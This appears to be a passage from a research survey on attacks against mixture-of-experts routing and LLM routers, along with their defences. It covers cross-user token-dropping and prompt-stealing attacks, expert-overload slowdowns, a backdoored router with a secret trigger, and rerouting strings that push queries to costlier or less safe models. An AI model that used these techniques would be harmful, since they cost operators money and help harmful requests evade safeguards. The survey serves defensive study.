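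*Block Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), by the same group, describes a simpler design with one switching block. The group trains five networks separately, keeps the lower part of each as a channel, and trains a shared upper part on top. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works, fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network every time but the switching network only 22.2% of the time. Using nine channels instead of five reduced this to 12.1%.

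A perturbation that is only just large enough for one draw can easily fail on the next, so this attack is poorly suited to a random model. The hierarchical switching study also tested a single block of five channels against a version of PGD that can use its full budget. At 8/255, PGD succeeded 85.5% of the time. It was allowed larger changes to the image, so this result isn't directly comparable with the 22.2%, but block switching is clearly much weaker than the 22.2% suggests. With three blocks of five channels, PGD's success rate fell to 65.9%.

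The random gated network of Cai and colleagues has far more paths. They store two versions of each of the 21 convolutional layers in a ResNet-20, and a random gate selects one version per layer, which gives 2²¹ paths, or more than two million. During training, they compute perturbed images that expose the weaknesses of some paths and train other paths to classify those images correctly.

These paths are less varied than you would expect from their number, because two randomly chosen paths use the same version of about half their layers. Cai and colleagues found that perturbations transferred between paths much more easily than between networks trained with DVERGE, a method that gives separate networks different weaknesses. They attribute this to the shared weights. Storing three versions of each layer instead of two made a single path slightly less robust, perhaps because each path got less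 training.

Most of Cai and colleagues' tests use one fixed path taken from the trained network, so the random gates serve mainly as a training method. At an attack budget of 0.01, a fixed path kept 52.4% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for an ordinary network, but at 0.03 the fixed path kept only 3.4%. They suggest that running the whole network with random gates may improve robustness against white-box attacks, but they don't report a test of this.

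### The case for and against randomised ensembles

The theoretical case for randomness comes from game theory. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, model defense and attack as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They assume that the attacker incurs a small penalty for changing inputs, for instance because many changes are easier to detect. Under this assumption, no deterministic classifier and deterministic attack can both be best responses to each other. They prove that for every deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case.

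Suppose, for example, that one perturbation fools classifier A but not B, another fools B but not A, and none fools both. An attacker can always defeat a model that uses only A or only B. A model that picks between them by coin toss is right at least half the time, whatever the attacker does.

In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021), Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues let the attacker choose at random too. They prove that the game then always has approximate equilibria, in which neither side can gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy.

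Pinot and colleagues also built such a mixture. They trained one classifier with ordinary adversarial training and a second on images attacked to fool the first, then picked between them at random. On CIFAR-10 the mixture had 55% accuracy under a PGD attack on the average loss, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that attacking the classifiers' average loss can miss perturbations that work. For example, suppose an attacker can change a two-pixel image by a Euclidean length of at most 1. Classifier A fails if the first pixel rises by more than 0.9, and classifier B fails if the second does. Raising only the first pixel by 1 fools A, so a model that picks between A and B by coin toss is wrong half the time. But an attack on the average loss raises both pixels equally, by about 0.71 each, which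 fools neither classifier. The measured accuracy under attack is then 100%, when the true figure is 50%.

Their own attack, ARC, starts with the most likely classifier and works through the others. It looks for the most direct way to fool each one, and keeps the change only if the mixture's average accuracy doesn't rise. They prove that for linear classifiers with two classes, ARC will find a harmful perturbation if one exists and all the classifiers label the image correctly. The table compares ARC with PGD on the average loss, using a perturbation budget of 8/255 for the first three datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. The mixtures use the training method of Pinot and colleagues.

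| Dataset | One adversarially trained model, PGD | Random mixture, PGD on the average | Random mixture, ARC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

The mixture seemed to gain more than 11 points on every dataset, but under ARC it did worse than the single model on all of them. It used the adversarially trained classifier about 90% of the time. On CIFAR-10, that classifier scored 45.66%, and 90% of that is 41.1%, almost exactly the mixture's score under ARC. The second classifier therefore seems to have contributed almost nothing under attack, and Dbouk and Shanbhag found that the best policy was never to use it.

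Restarting PGD from ten random points didn't strengthen the attack. The perturbations had a higher average loss than those from a single random start, but the classifiers' accuracy rose slightly, from 61.10% to 62.95%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three DVERGE networks, each picked a third of the time. Each network correctly classified about 87% of images attacked to fool one of the others. If no perturbation could fool two of them at once, the random mixture could keep up to 67% accuracy. PGD on the networks' average left 43.36% accuracy, but ARC left 14.88%, so on average more than 2.5 of the three networks misclassified each image attacked with ARC, even though perturbations made for one network transferred poorly to the others.

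The random draw still helped the DVERGE networks somewhat. In tests by Cai and colleagues, a single network from a set of three had 0% accuracy at a budget of 0.03. The experiments are consistent with the theory: a better mixture may exist for every classifier, even though one adversarially trained network beat the mixtures that researchers built. These results also make the tests of random switching less reassuring, because those tests accounted for the randomness mainly by averaging the gradients.

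Dbouk and Shanbhag assume that the random choice doesn't depend on the input. A router that adds noise to its usual scores doesn't meet this condition, because an attacker can still alter the input to make the router more likely to pick a weak expert.

### Accuracy on clean images

Random routing usually reduces clean accuracy only slightly if training makes every path work. The table compares each CIFAR-10 design with an ordinary network of the same type. For block switching, the figure for the ordinary network is the average of the five networks that supplied the channels.

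| Design | Ordinary network | With random routing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immunity, five experts | 95.01% | 93.46% |
| Block switching, five channels | 78.97% | 78.73% |
| Hierarchical switching, two blocks of 30 | 79.17% | 78.69% |
| Hierarchical switching, three blocks of five | 79.17% | 74.92% |

The version with three blocks lost a substantial 4 points of accuracy but was more robust than those with one or two blocks of five. In Immunity, most of the 1.55-point drop may come from the two heatmap loss terms, since the plain mixture was 0.27 points below a single GoogLeNet. Immunity runs five networks per image, whereas the switching designs run one path and need about as much computation as an ordinary network.

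A model that chooses its route at random can also give different answers to the same image on different runs. Cai and colleagues report that their network's accuracy fluctuates by 1 to 2 points when it does this, which is one reason they prefer a fixed route.

### Randomness only during training

*Divided We Fall*, the soft-gated model from December 2025, uses random choices only in training. Of its nine experts, one is pretrained on clean images, four on FGSM attacks and four on PGD attacks. The training procedure randomly picks the budget of each FGSM attack from 0.01 to 0.09 and the number of PGD steps from 10 to 50, so that the experts don't adapt to one attack setting. It then trains the experts and the gate together on clean and attacked images.

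The finished model always gives the same image the same weights and the same answer, so any robustness has to come from the trained parameters. The attacker also knows which configuration to attack, but evaluators don't have to average over random draws.

The model had 91.19% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 64.7% under 20-step PGD at 8/255, but the same attack seemed weak in the retest of AdvMoE. The attack left an undefended GoogLeNet with 38.59% accuracy, close to the 38.10% in Immunity's tests. Both GoogLeNets have a clean accuracy of 95.01%, so the two studies may have used the same trained network. *Divided We Fall* cites Immunity but doesn't include it in its comparisons. It also leaves a test of the random training settings to future work, so it's unclear how much they contribute.

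## Attacks through other users' inputs in a shared batch

Hayes and colleagues showed that an attacker can change a model's answer to another user's prompt by filling an expert that accepts only a limited number of tokens per batch. They tested this on Mixtral after adding such a limit, which it doesn't normally have. Open models now often run without these limits, which blocks the attack but leaves the service open to prompts that overload a few experts and slow every request in the batch.

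### How one user's tokens displace another's

The limit, or capacity, is the same for every expert in a layer:

capacity = k · C · B · T / n, rounded to a whole number.

Here n is the number of experts in the layer, k is the number each token uses, B is the number of inputs in the batch and T is the number of tokens per input. If the router spread the tokens evenly, each expert would get kBT/n of them. The capacity factor C sets how far the limit is above or below that share.

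A common method goes through the batch in order and sends each token to its highest-scoring expert, then goes through again for the second choices, and so on. If a token's expert is full, the model either sends the token to an expert with room or drops it, which means passing it unchanged to the next layer.

Suppose a batch has four tokens, there are two experts with a capacity of two tokens each, and each token uses one expert. The attacker's tokens a₁ and a₂ come first, followed by the victim's tokens v₁ and v₂. The router ranks expert 1 first for both of the victim's tokens.

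| The attacker's tokens prefer | Expert 1 gets | Expert 2 gets | Effect on the victim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert 2 | v₁, v₂ | a₁, a₂ | None |
| One expert each | a₁, v₁ | a₂ | The model drops v₂ or sends it to expert 2 |
| Expert 1 | a₁, a₂ | – | The model drops v₁ and v₂ or sends them to expert 2 |

The gate gives the victim's tokens the same scores in all three rows. The configuration changes only because expert 1 is full.

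Coming first in the batch doesn't fully protect the victim if each token uses two experts. Suppose the victim's tokens come first and prefer expert 1, while the attacker's prefer expert 2. The first choices fill both experts, so the victim's tokens never reach expert 2, their second choice.

Adversarial training on single inputs can't address these attacks because it covers only changes δ to an input x, and here δ is zero. Even a model that resists every such change when x is processed alone can fail when other inputs in the batch cause x to lose its experts. A designer could train on batches that contain hostile inputs, or drop tokens at random during training, but it is simpler to stop inputs from affecting one another.

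### The attack on a modified Mixtral

Hayes and colleagues used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B. The victim's prompt, "Solve the following equation: 1+1=", has 12 tokens. It shared a batch with seven attacker prompts of the same length, for a total of 96 tokens. They set the capacity to 38 tokens, compared with an even share of 24. The attack succeeded if "2" was no longer the model's most likely next token.

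The search started with random tokens in the attacker's prompts, replaced tokens at random, and kept the replacements that most reduced the probability of the right answer. By round 60 of 1,000, the attacker's tokens had filled one expert's capacity, and the model dropped the only victim token that had been routed to that expert. The most likely answer changed from "2" to "1".

This was an easy target because the model had assigned "2" a probability of only 25.9% and "1" about 20%. The expert was also full from the start, with 37 of the attacker's tokens and one of the victim's, so the attacker needed only one more token there.

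The attacker didn't need the model's parameters but needed its output scores for the victim's prompt. The attacker also controlled every other input and the order of the batch, and always put the victim's prompt last. An outsider would rarely have that much control over a real service. The attack would be more practical if prompts prepared for one victim also harmed others. Hayes and colleagues tested their prepared prompts on two other sums. They report, as anecdotal evidence, that the model got one wrong and that the right answer to the other became slightly less likely.

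In another test, they tried to fill a particular expert, which requires access to the model's internals while preparing the prompts. That expert had a capacity of 20 and initially processed six of the victim's 12 tokens. Within 28 rounds, the model was dropping all six.

### Larger buffers, shuffled batches and sampled experts

Removing the limit stops this attack completely, because no expert can then be full. Hayes and colleagues confirmed that their attack fails on unmodified Mixtral. It also failed against three other defenses, though these don't guarantee protection.

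The simplest defense is to give each expert a larger capacity. The attack worked when each expert could take 20% or 40% of the batch's tokens, but not when it could take 50% or more. The weak search may explain some of these failures, because even at 80% an expert has room for only 77 tokens and the attacker has 84. Huang and colleagues' repeated-token prompts send nearly all their tokens to the same few experts, so a better attack might fill even a large buffer if the victim needed one of those experts.

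Shuffling the batch stops the attacker from controlling the order. The attack failed when the victim's prompt came first, and when eight prompts are shuffled, the victim's comes last only one time in eight. Even if the attack worked only then, it would have a 74% chance of succeeding at least once in ten batches. An attacker who doesn't care which user suffers could keep sending the prompts. For sensitive queries, Hayes and colleagues suggest running the model twice with different orders and investigating if the answers differ significantly.

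The remaining measure samples each token's experts using the gate's scores as probabilities, instead of always taking the top k. The attacker then can't be sure which experts to fill. But the model will sometimes use experts that the gate scored low, and Hayes and colleagues don't report how this affects its ordinary answers. They also don't report an attack that averages over random orders or routes, the approach that broke several random defences for images.

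### Whether current models still drop tokens

The attack requires the model to have a capacity limit while serving users, and such limits seem uncommon in the main open models. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 drops no tokens in training or in use. *Rethinking Sparse Mixture of Experts from a Unified Perspective* (2025) measured a drop rate of 0% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct with its own router on six benchmarks.

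*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that gives a token bit-for-bit identical output regardless of its position in the batch. The stated aims are reproducibility and easier debugging, and this property also rules out dropping a token because of its position. Some training software still drops tokens. *X-MoE* (2025), a system for training on supercomputers, enforces a limit on tokens per expert that the user sets beforehand.

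Limits on each expert's load could return to deployed models because they save time. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that the busiest expert in the small open model OLMoE can get more than seven times the average load on ordinary text, while the other experts wait for it. Limiting each expert to 1.5 times the average load made the MoE layers 30% faster and lowered the average score on eight benchmarks only from 64.0 to 63.1.

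That result depends on which tokens the model drops. When it dropped the last tokens in the batch, the score fell to 55.1. He and colleagues instead drop the tokens with the lowest gate scores, and they point out that the order of the batch then doesn't matter. This would defeat an attack that relies on position, but an attacker whose tokens score higher for an expert could still push out the victim's tokens, and shuffling the batch wouldn't help.

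### Leaks between users

The competition for places can also reveal what another user wrote. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks its highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch. The attacker submits the known part of the victim's prompt followed by a guess at the next token. If the guess is right, it and the victim's token have identical scores. When they compete for an expert's last place, their order in the batch decides which one gets it, so reversing the order changes the attacker's output. A wrong guess doesn't produce this change.

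The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages in full, using up to about 100 queries per character on average. Each message was a common English word, so the attacker only had to choose among 26 letters and a space. The model was Mixtral's first two layers, with expert-choice routing instead of its own router and some values rounded to make ties more likely.

The attacker also needs a copy of the model, control over the batch's order, and the victim's prompt in the same batch for every query. To interpret the outputs, the attacker must work out which experts selected a token. Each of the eight experts in a layer may or may not select it, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible routes through two layers and 2²⁵⁶ through all 32 layers of Mixtral. Yona and colleagues consider the attack infeasible against real systems for now, though they expect better versions. An attacker who can already guess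 the whole message needs only two queries to confirm it.

Expert-choice routing is far from current practice. Qwen3's router, for example, selects experts for each token, and when *Rethinking Sparse Mixture of Experts from a Unified Perspective* switched the model to expert choice, it dropped about 3% of tokens.

Yona and colleagues' first defence is to keep each user's data independent of everyone else's in the batch. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) built a tool that can prove this independence by analysing a model's computation graph (*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*). They found more than 200 models on Hugging Face in which one input could affect another. The cause was dynamic quantisation, which rounds numbers on a scale computed while the model runs. Removing capacity limits therefore doesn't by itself isolate users.

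Expert selections can also reveal a prompt when users' inputs don't affect one another. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a decoder to recover text from the experts that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b selected. The decoder recovered 91.2% of tokens correctly in 32-token passages. For each token, the model picks 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. Each pick has 35,960 possible outcomes, so it can carry up to about 15 bits. Identifying a token in the model's vocabulary takes less than 18 bits, so the 24 picks together can carry enough information even if they are partly redundant.

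The decoder needs the routes, which an operator of one machine in a distributed service might be able to see. *MoEcho* (2025) shows that someone sharing the victim's hardware can infer the routes from traces such as the graphics processor's performance counters. Nuriyev and Kulp recommend protecting routing records as carefully as the text itself.

### Overloading a few experts

Huang and colleagues' repeated-token attack works because an expert without a capacity limit must process every token it receives. The researchers measured how much longer users waited for the first token of a reply when attack prompts replaced half or all of the requests in a batch. A value of 1.50 means the wait was 50% longer.

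| Model | 8 processors, half the batch | 8 processors, whole batch | 32 processors, half the batch | 32 processors, whole batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.61 | 2.48 | – | – |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1.50 | 1.91 | – | – |
| Kimi-Linear-Instruct | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.53 | 2.15 |

Spreading the experts over more processors makes the problem worse because each processor's fair share of the work shrinks. With M processors, E_d experts on each and k experts per token, the busiest processor can carry at most

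min(k, E_d) / (k / M)

times an even share. For Qwen3 on 32 processors, with k = 8 and E_d = 4, this is 16. The measured delay is far smaller, partly because the attacker can't choose which experts the repeated token will use, and they usually sit on several processors.

Huang and colleagues also sent a few 20,000-token attack prompts to commercial services. The low ends of the 95% confidence intervals ranged from 1.5 to 4.7 times the wait for normal prompts. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figure was 2.4, compared with 1.20 on the researchers' own eight processors. The service may use a different setup, or something besides routing may have added to the delay. These tests measured the attacker's own requests, so they don't show how long other customers waited.

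Moving experts between processors only partly defends against the attack. The serving software vLLM can do this because real traffic often loads experts unevenly. Huang and colleagues simulated such rebalancing for Qwen3 on 32 processors and scored how strongly the attack concentrated work on one processor. The score was 0.38 when the system had processed only normal traffic and 0.33 after it had processed the attack. Placing the most vulnerable experts on separate processors in advance lowered it to 0.25. No placement helps Llama-4-Scout, which sends each token to only one routed expert.

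Keeping several copies of busy experts could spread the load. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes a method that divides work among such copies, which raised total throughput by 0.84% to 7.34% on three ordinary benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure how well the method works under attack.

A filter could also use a second language model to reject repetitive prompts, which have low perplexity. In Huang and colleagues' measurements, the attack prompts had a perplexity between 1.1 and 2.0, and the code samples never went below 3.8. This suggests that the filter could let legitimate code through, although they argue that it would block some. Their other objection, that running a second model on every request takes time and memory, is more convincing.

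An attacker who supplied the model doesn't need repetition. In *Trigger the Straggler*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed only the routers of three open models so that, after a secret phrase, 92% to 96% of token assignments went to experts on one processor. With Mixtral on four processors, the phrase made the slowest 1% of requests wait at least 1.43 times as long for a first token and reduced throughput by 14%.

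An operator can detect this attack by monitoring each processor's share of the assignments, which would be 25% if the load were even. An alarm set to sound when one processor's share exceeded 32.5% caught the attack when at least 20% of prompts contained the phrase, but missed it at 10%. Retraining the routers on ordinary text for 2.8 hours, with a loss that rewards balance, cut the target experts' share when the phrase was present from 94.5% to 24.3%, about the same as in the original model.

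## Routers that choose between language models

Some routers choose between whole language models instead of experts inside one. In a service with a cheap and an expensive model, a router can read each query and use the cheap model whenever it seems good enough. An attacker may mislead this router just to get correct answers from the expensive model at someone else's cost. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) showed that adding a short string of tokens can send most queries to the expensive model. Later studies found that attackers can also push queries the other way, towards models that answer badly or refuse less.

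### How a router scores a query

Most of these routers estimate P(q), the probability that the expensive model would give the better answer to query q. They use the expensive model if P(q) ≥ τ and the cheap one otherwise. The operator uses sample queries to choose the threshold τ, for example so that half of them go to each model.

A threshold set using one kind of query can fail for another. When Shafran and colleagues set the threshold τ using general chat queries, about 98% of multiple-choice and school mathematics questions went to the expensive model, even without an attack.

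Most attack studies use four routers from RouteLLM, an open-source project that covers the common designs:

- The similarity router looks up past queries that resemble the new one and gives more weight to how people judged the two models' answers to those.
- The matrix factorisation router computes a score for each model on the query and applies a sigmoid to the difference.
- The BERT router is a small text classifier that gives probabilities for a win, a tie and a loss.
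- The LLM router is a language model with 8 billion parameters that predicts, on a scale of 1 to 5, how well the cheap model would do. P(q) is the probability of a score below 4.

If the LLM router gives scores of 4 and 5 a combined probability of 0.8, then P(q) is 0.2. This is below a threshold of 0.34, so the router sends the query to the cheap model.

Cascades work differently. They ask the cheapest model first and move on to the next one only if a classifier judges the answer inadequate.

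### Routers in products

GPT-5 launched in August 2025 with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the router considers the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". In September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced tests of a second kind of routing, which sends sensitive or emotional messages to a model that handles them more carefully (Willison (2025) reproduces the statement). In November, OpenAI said GPT-5.1 Auto would continue to route each query, according to another post by Willison (2025). But on December 11 the company removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*.

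Developers can also buy routing as a service. Shafran and colleagues list Unify, NotDiamond, OpenRouter and Martian, which advertised savings of up to 98%. Microsoft's Azure has a router too.

GPT-5's router is designed to follow some instructions in the query, so users can easily influence it. But Shafran and colleagues found that plain instructions to treat a query as complex worked poorly on the RouteLLM routers. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends relying on data that the application controls, such as the type of task and the customer's account, rather than on instructions in the message. This should stop the simplest attacks, but a router that ignored the message entirely couldn't tell an easy question from a hard one.

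The system card also says that OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as when users switch models. *Smart Model Routing* warns that attackers might be able to bias such a router by sending many queries and influencing the recorded outcomes, but it reports no such attack.

### Moving queries to the expensive model

Shafran and colleagues consider two motives. One attacker wants to increase the operator's bill. Another wants to use the expensive model at a discount, and so needs the answers to stay good. For example, if an application charges 1 cent per query because it expects to use mostly the cheap model, and the expensive model costs 3 cents per query, the attacker saves 2 cents on each rerouted query.

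In both cases the attacker controls part of the prompt. The attacker searches for a short string that the router scores highly, then puts the same string in front of every query. Image attacks have a perturbation budget, but a token can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can. The practical limits are the length of the added text and whether the model can still answer the question.

The table shows the share of queries that moved from the cheap model to the expensive one when the attacker had full knowledge of the router. MT-Bench contains open-ended questions, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K contains school math problems.

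| Questions | Similarity | Matrix factorisation | BERT | LLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| MMLU | 90% | 78% | 100% | 95% |
| GSM8K | 98% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

No query moved the other way, so the attacker can add the string to everything without guessing which queries need it.

Adding the string to a query left the answers about as good or improved them, because it changes the small classifier's choice of model but mostly doesn't affect the chosen model's answer. With GPT-4 as the expensive model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62–68% to 85–90%, depending on the router. On MT-Bench, where the two models were closer in performance, scores barely changed. The responses sometimes mentioned the jumbled characters before answering the query.

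In their main tests, Shafran and colleagues used a small Llama model as the expensive one. That model scored 57% on GSM8K on its own, but accuracy rose to between 63% and 67% under attack. Rerouting alone can't explain a score above the expensive model's own. The attacks were tested on 100 questions, so a different sample of questions might account for the gap.

### Routers the attacker cannot inspect

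An attacker who can't see the router can prepare the text on a different one. The table shows Shafran and colleagues' results for text prepared separately for each query, averaged over the three sets of questions.

| Text prepared on | Similarity | Matrix factorisation | BERT | LLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity | – | 99% | 69% | 78% |
| Matrix factorisation | 98% | – | 66% | 66% |
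| BERT | 85% | 50% | – | 68% |
| LLM | 88% | 44% | 59% | – |

The similarity and matrix factorisation routers both work from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the query's meaning, which may be why text transfers so well between them. The averages include some failures, such as on MMLU, where text prepared on the LLM router rerouted only 11% of queries on the matrix factorisation router.

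Shafran and colleagues also tried 40 prepared strings on commercial services in late 2024. On Unify, the strings rerouted 79% to 91% of the cheap queries and raised the cost of 72 questions from $0.13 to about $0.22. On OpenRouter, only 9 of the 40 strings had any effect, but each sent every query to GPT-4o, raising the cost from $0.03 to $0.25.

OpenRouter's bill grew so much because it had been sending 96% of the queries to a cheap model. If the expensive model costs r times as much per query and normally gets a share p of them, rerouting everything multiplies the bill by

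r / (pr + 1 − p).

With r = 20, this is 1.9 when half the queries already go to the expensive model, and 11 when only 4% do. The operators who save the most by routing can therefore lose the most, but no operator pays more than it would without a router.

NotDiamond was less affected. It already sent 82% of queries to the expensive model, and the strings moved 15% to 21% of the rest there while moving 1% to 3% the other way. The expensive model's share therefore grew by at most about 3 points. Shafran and colleagues call the attack effective against NotDiamond, but it would add little to the bill.

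Tang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Route to Rome Attack*, adapted the attack to each hidden router by sending it 120 queries, recording which model it chose, and training a combination of open routers to imitate it. On OpenRouter this cost $0.98. They then searched for text of at most 30 tokens that made the imitation choose an expensive model. Their success rate counts every query that reaches an expensive model, including those that would have reached one without the attack. The last column corrects for this by giving the smallest share of queries that the attack must have moved from cheap models to expensive ones, out of those that would otherwise have gone to cheap models.

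| Router | Expensive, no attack | Expensive, attack | Cheap queries moved, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RouteLLM, BERT | 40% | 89% | 82% |
| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | 56% | 95% | 89% |
| GraphRouter | 64% | 87% | 64% |
| RouterDC | 72% | 94% | 79% |
| P2L | 67% | 74% | 21% |
| OpenRouter | 27% | 74% | 64% |

The cost per token on OpenRouter rose 2.7-fold on MMLU and 2.9-fold on another set of questions. On P2L, the optimised text did no better than appending "Let's think step by step".

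Tang and colleagues report that their attack beats the earlier one by Shafran and colleagues, which reached only 44% on OpenRouter. However, they tested both attacks with the added text at the end of the query, and Shafran and colleagues had found that their own attack works better with the text at the front.

ChatGPT doesn't reveal GPT-5's routing decisions, so Tang and colleagues looked for signs of them in the answers. They sent 50 questions with and without text prepared on OpenRouter, and used a classifier to score how closely each answer resembled the reasoning model's. The added text raised the average score from 0.41 to 0.69. The fast model averaged 0.23 and the reasoning model 0.87. If each average is a weighted mix of the two models' scores, the reasoning model's share of the answers rose from about 28% to 72%. However, the added text might have changed the style of the answers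 without changing which model wrote them. A judge preferred the answers produced with the added text 64% of the time, but with 50 questions a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

### Moving queries to the cheap model

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that push the RouteLLM routers toward either the expensive model, GPT-4o, or the cheap one, Mixtral. The table gives the share of queries that moved to the other model when the attacker could see the router's scores. The last column gives the share of 250 harmful prompts that got a harmful answer before and after the attack.

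| Router | GSM8K, to expensive | GSM8K, to cheap | Harmful prompts, to cheap | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 98.6% | 74.2% | 23.4% | 45.2% → 52.4% |
| Matrix factorisation | 99.2% | 94.8% | 92.4% | 42.8% → 73.4% |
| Similarity | 89.6% | 71.4% | 44.8% | 45.2% → 58.9% |
| LLM | 85.8% | 10.4% | 8.7% | 40.4% → 39.5% |

Making a router send queries to the cheap model is harder than making it send them to the expensive one, probably because, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, odd added text makes a query look more complicated. With the LLM router, text meant to send queries to the cheap model slightly increased the share that went to the expensive model. When the attack does work, it can greatly reduce accuracy. With the matrix factorisation router, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 38.0% to 15.1%.

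An attacker may need to change a router's score only slightly. The attack that moved 89.6% of the similarity router's queries meant for the cheaper model raised P(q) by only 1.6 percentage points on average. This router's scores lie so close together that nearly every query is near the threshold, much like a gate that gives two experts nearly equal scores.

Even without an attack, these routers do about as well as random choice on some tasks. On GSM8K, GPT-4o scored 58% and Mixtral 14%, so choosing between them at random would score about 36%. The four routers scored between 33% and 38%. On the harmful prompts, random choice would produce harmful answers 43.2% of the time, and the routers produced them 40.4% to 45.2% of the time. Training a router to save money doesn't teach it to treat a short harmful request as difficult, and Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*,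 also found that routers sent most harmful prompts to the weaker model, which made attacks on the models themselves more successful.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker in the cost and quality attacks intercepts other people's queries and adds text to them. This attacker could just change the question, so a malicious user trying to reach a model with weaker safeguards is the more realistic threat.

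*Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (2026) presents SCRouter, a router that considers safety when choosing a model. It estimates how relevant a query is to security and gives the models' robustness more weight when the estimate is high. Suppose a cheap model scores 0.85 for usefulness and 0.30 for safety, while an expensive one scores 0.90 for both but has 0.10 deducted for its extra cost. With a security weight of 0.05, a weighted average favors the cheap model, 0.82 to 0.80. With a weight of 0.8, it favors the expensive one, 0.80 to 0.41. An attacker could try to lower the estimate, since it comes from a simple classifier applied to the query.

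### Filters and other defences

A defence has to cost much less than the expensive model, or the operator might as well drop the router. Shafran and colleagues first tried a filter that flags queries with unusually high perplexity. For the similarity router on GSM8K, it caught 97% of the altered queries and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. They then added a term to the attack that kept the text's perplexity close to normal, and the same filter caught none of the altered queries in the example they show. The added term reduced the share of queries moved from the cheap model to the expensive one from 94% to 81%, averaged over the four routers and three sets of questions.

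Zhang and colleagues tested a majority vote among all four routers. Nearly every attack still succeeded because text added to fool one router also works on the others. Voting helps only when the models have different weaknesses, as the random ensembles of image classifiers also showed.

The RerouteGuard defence is a classifier that compares each new query with four normal ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons suggest an attack. Its contrastive loss resembles RobustDet's triplet loss. RerouteGuard detected almost every attack in the standard tests, took 0.009 seconds per query, and misclassified about 4% of genuinely complex queries. A similar classifier without the comparisons flagged more than 85% of normal MMLU and GSM8K questions.

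The strings in the standard tests were new but came from the same attack methods as the training data. When Zhang and colleagues ran an attack that had full access to the filter and took it into account, 26% to 32% of queries reached the expensive model. An attack that used only the scores of the router and the filter never succeeded, but this result is less convincing because the attack scored the added text alone, whereas the filter reads it together with the query.

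The best response to a flagged query depends on the attacker's aim. Shafran and colleagues mention sending such queries to the cheap model, which would thwart an attacker trying to run up costs but give a user with a harmful request what they wanted.

Unlike the operator of an image classifier, a router's operator can check its choices afterwards without knowing the right answers. Bills or logs record which model answered, so the operator can notice when one user's queries nearly always reach the expensive model. Shafran and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold for each user to keep the share of queries sent to that model steady. This would penalise people with hard questions, and an attacker could get around it by opening many accounts. Seeing the router's choices also helps attackers. Tang and colleagues' method depends on it, and OpenRouter, Switchpoint, NotDiamond and Azure all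 show customers which model the router chose.

### Refusals and the experts inside a model

Studies from 2026 find that safe refusals in mixture-of-experts language models depend on a small share of the experts, so routing inside a model also bears on safety. One response is to limit how far the routing can move. *CertMoE* (2026) adds randomness to the router's input and ranks the experts by how likely the router is then to select them. It certifies that

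T_K(x′) ⊆ T_Z(x) whenever x′ differs from x in at most d positions.

T_K(x′) is the set of K experts that the router selects for the altered input, and T_Z(x) is a larger pool of the Z experts that it ranks highest for the original. If the router picks two experts out of eight and the pool has four, no permitted change to the input can make it select any of the other four. A second stage then builds a smaller network from the pools and tries to prove that its prediction can't change.

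The second stage is needed because the routing can still vary within the pool. Four experts allow six pairs in each layer, and over 32 layers that makes about 8 × 10²⁴ routes, too many to check one at a time. A larger pool makes the first certificate easier to obtain but leaves more routes for the second to cover.

Containment keeps the routing near its usual experts and doesn't train more of them to refuse. If the model already answers a harmful request, a certificate only guarantees that it will keep doing so under small changes. The certificate also measures change by the number of positions that differ, so it doesn't directly cover text inserted at the front of a prompt, which shifts everything after it.
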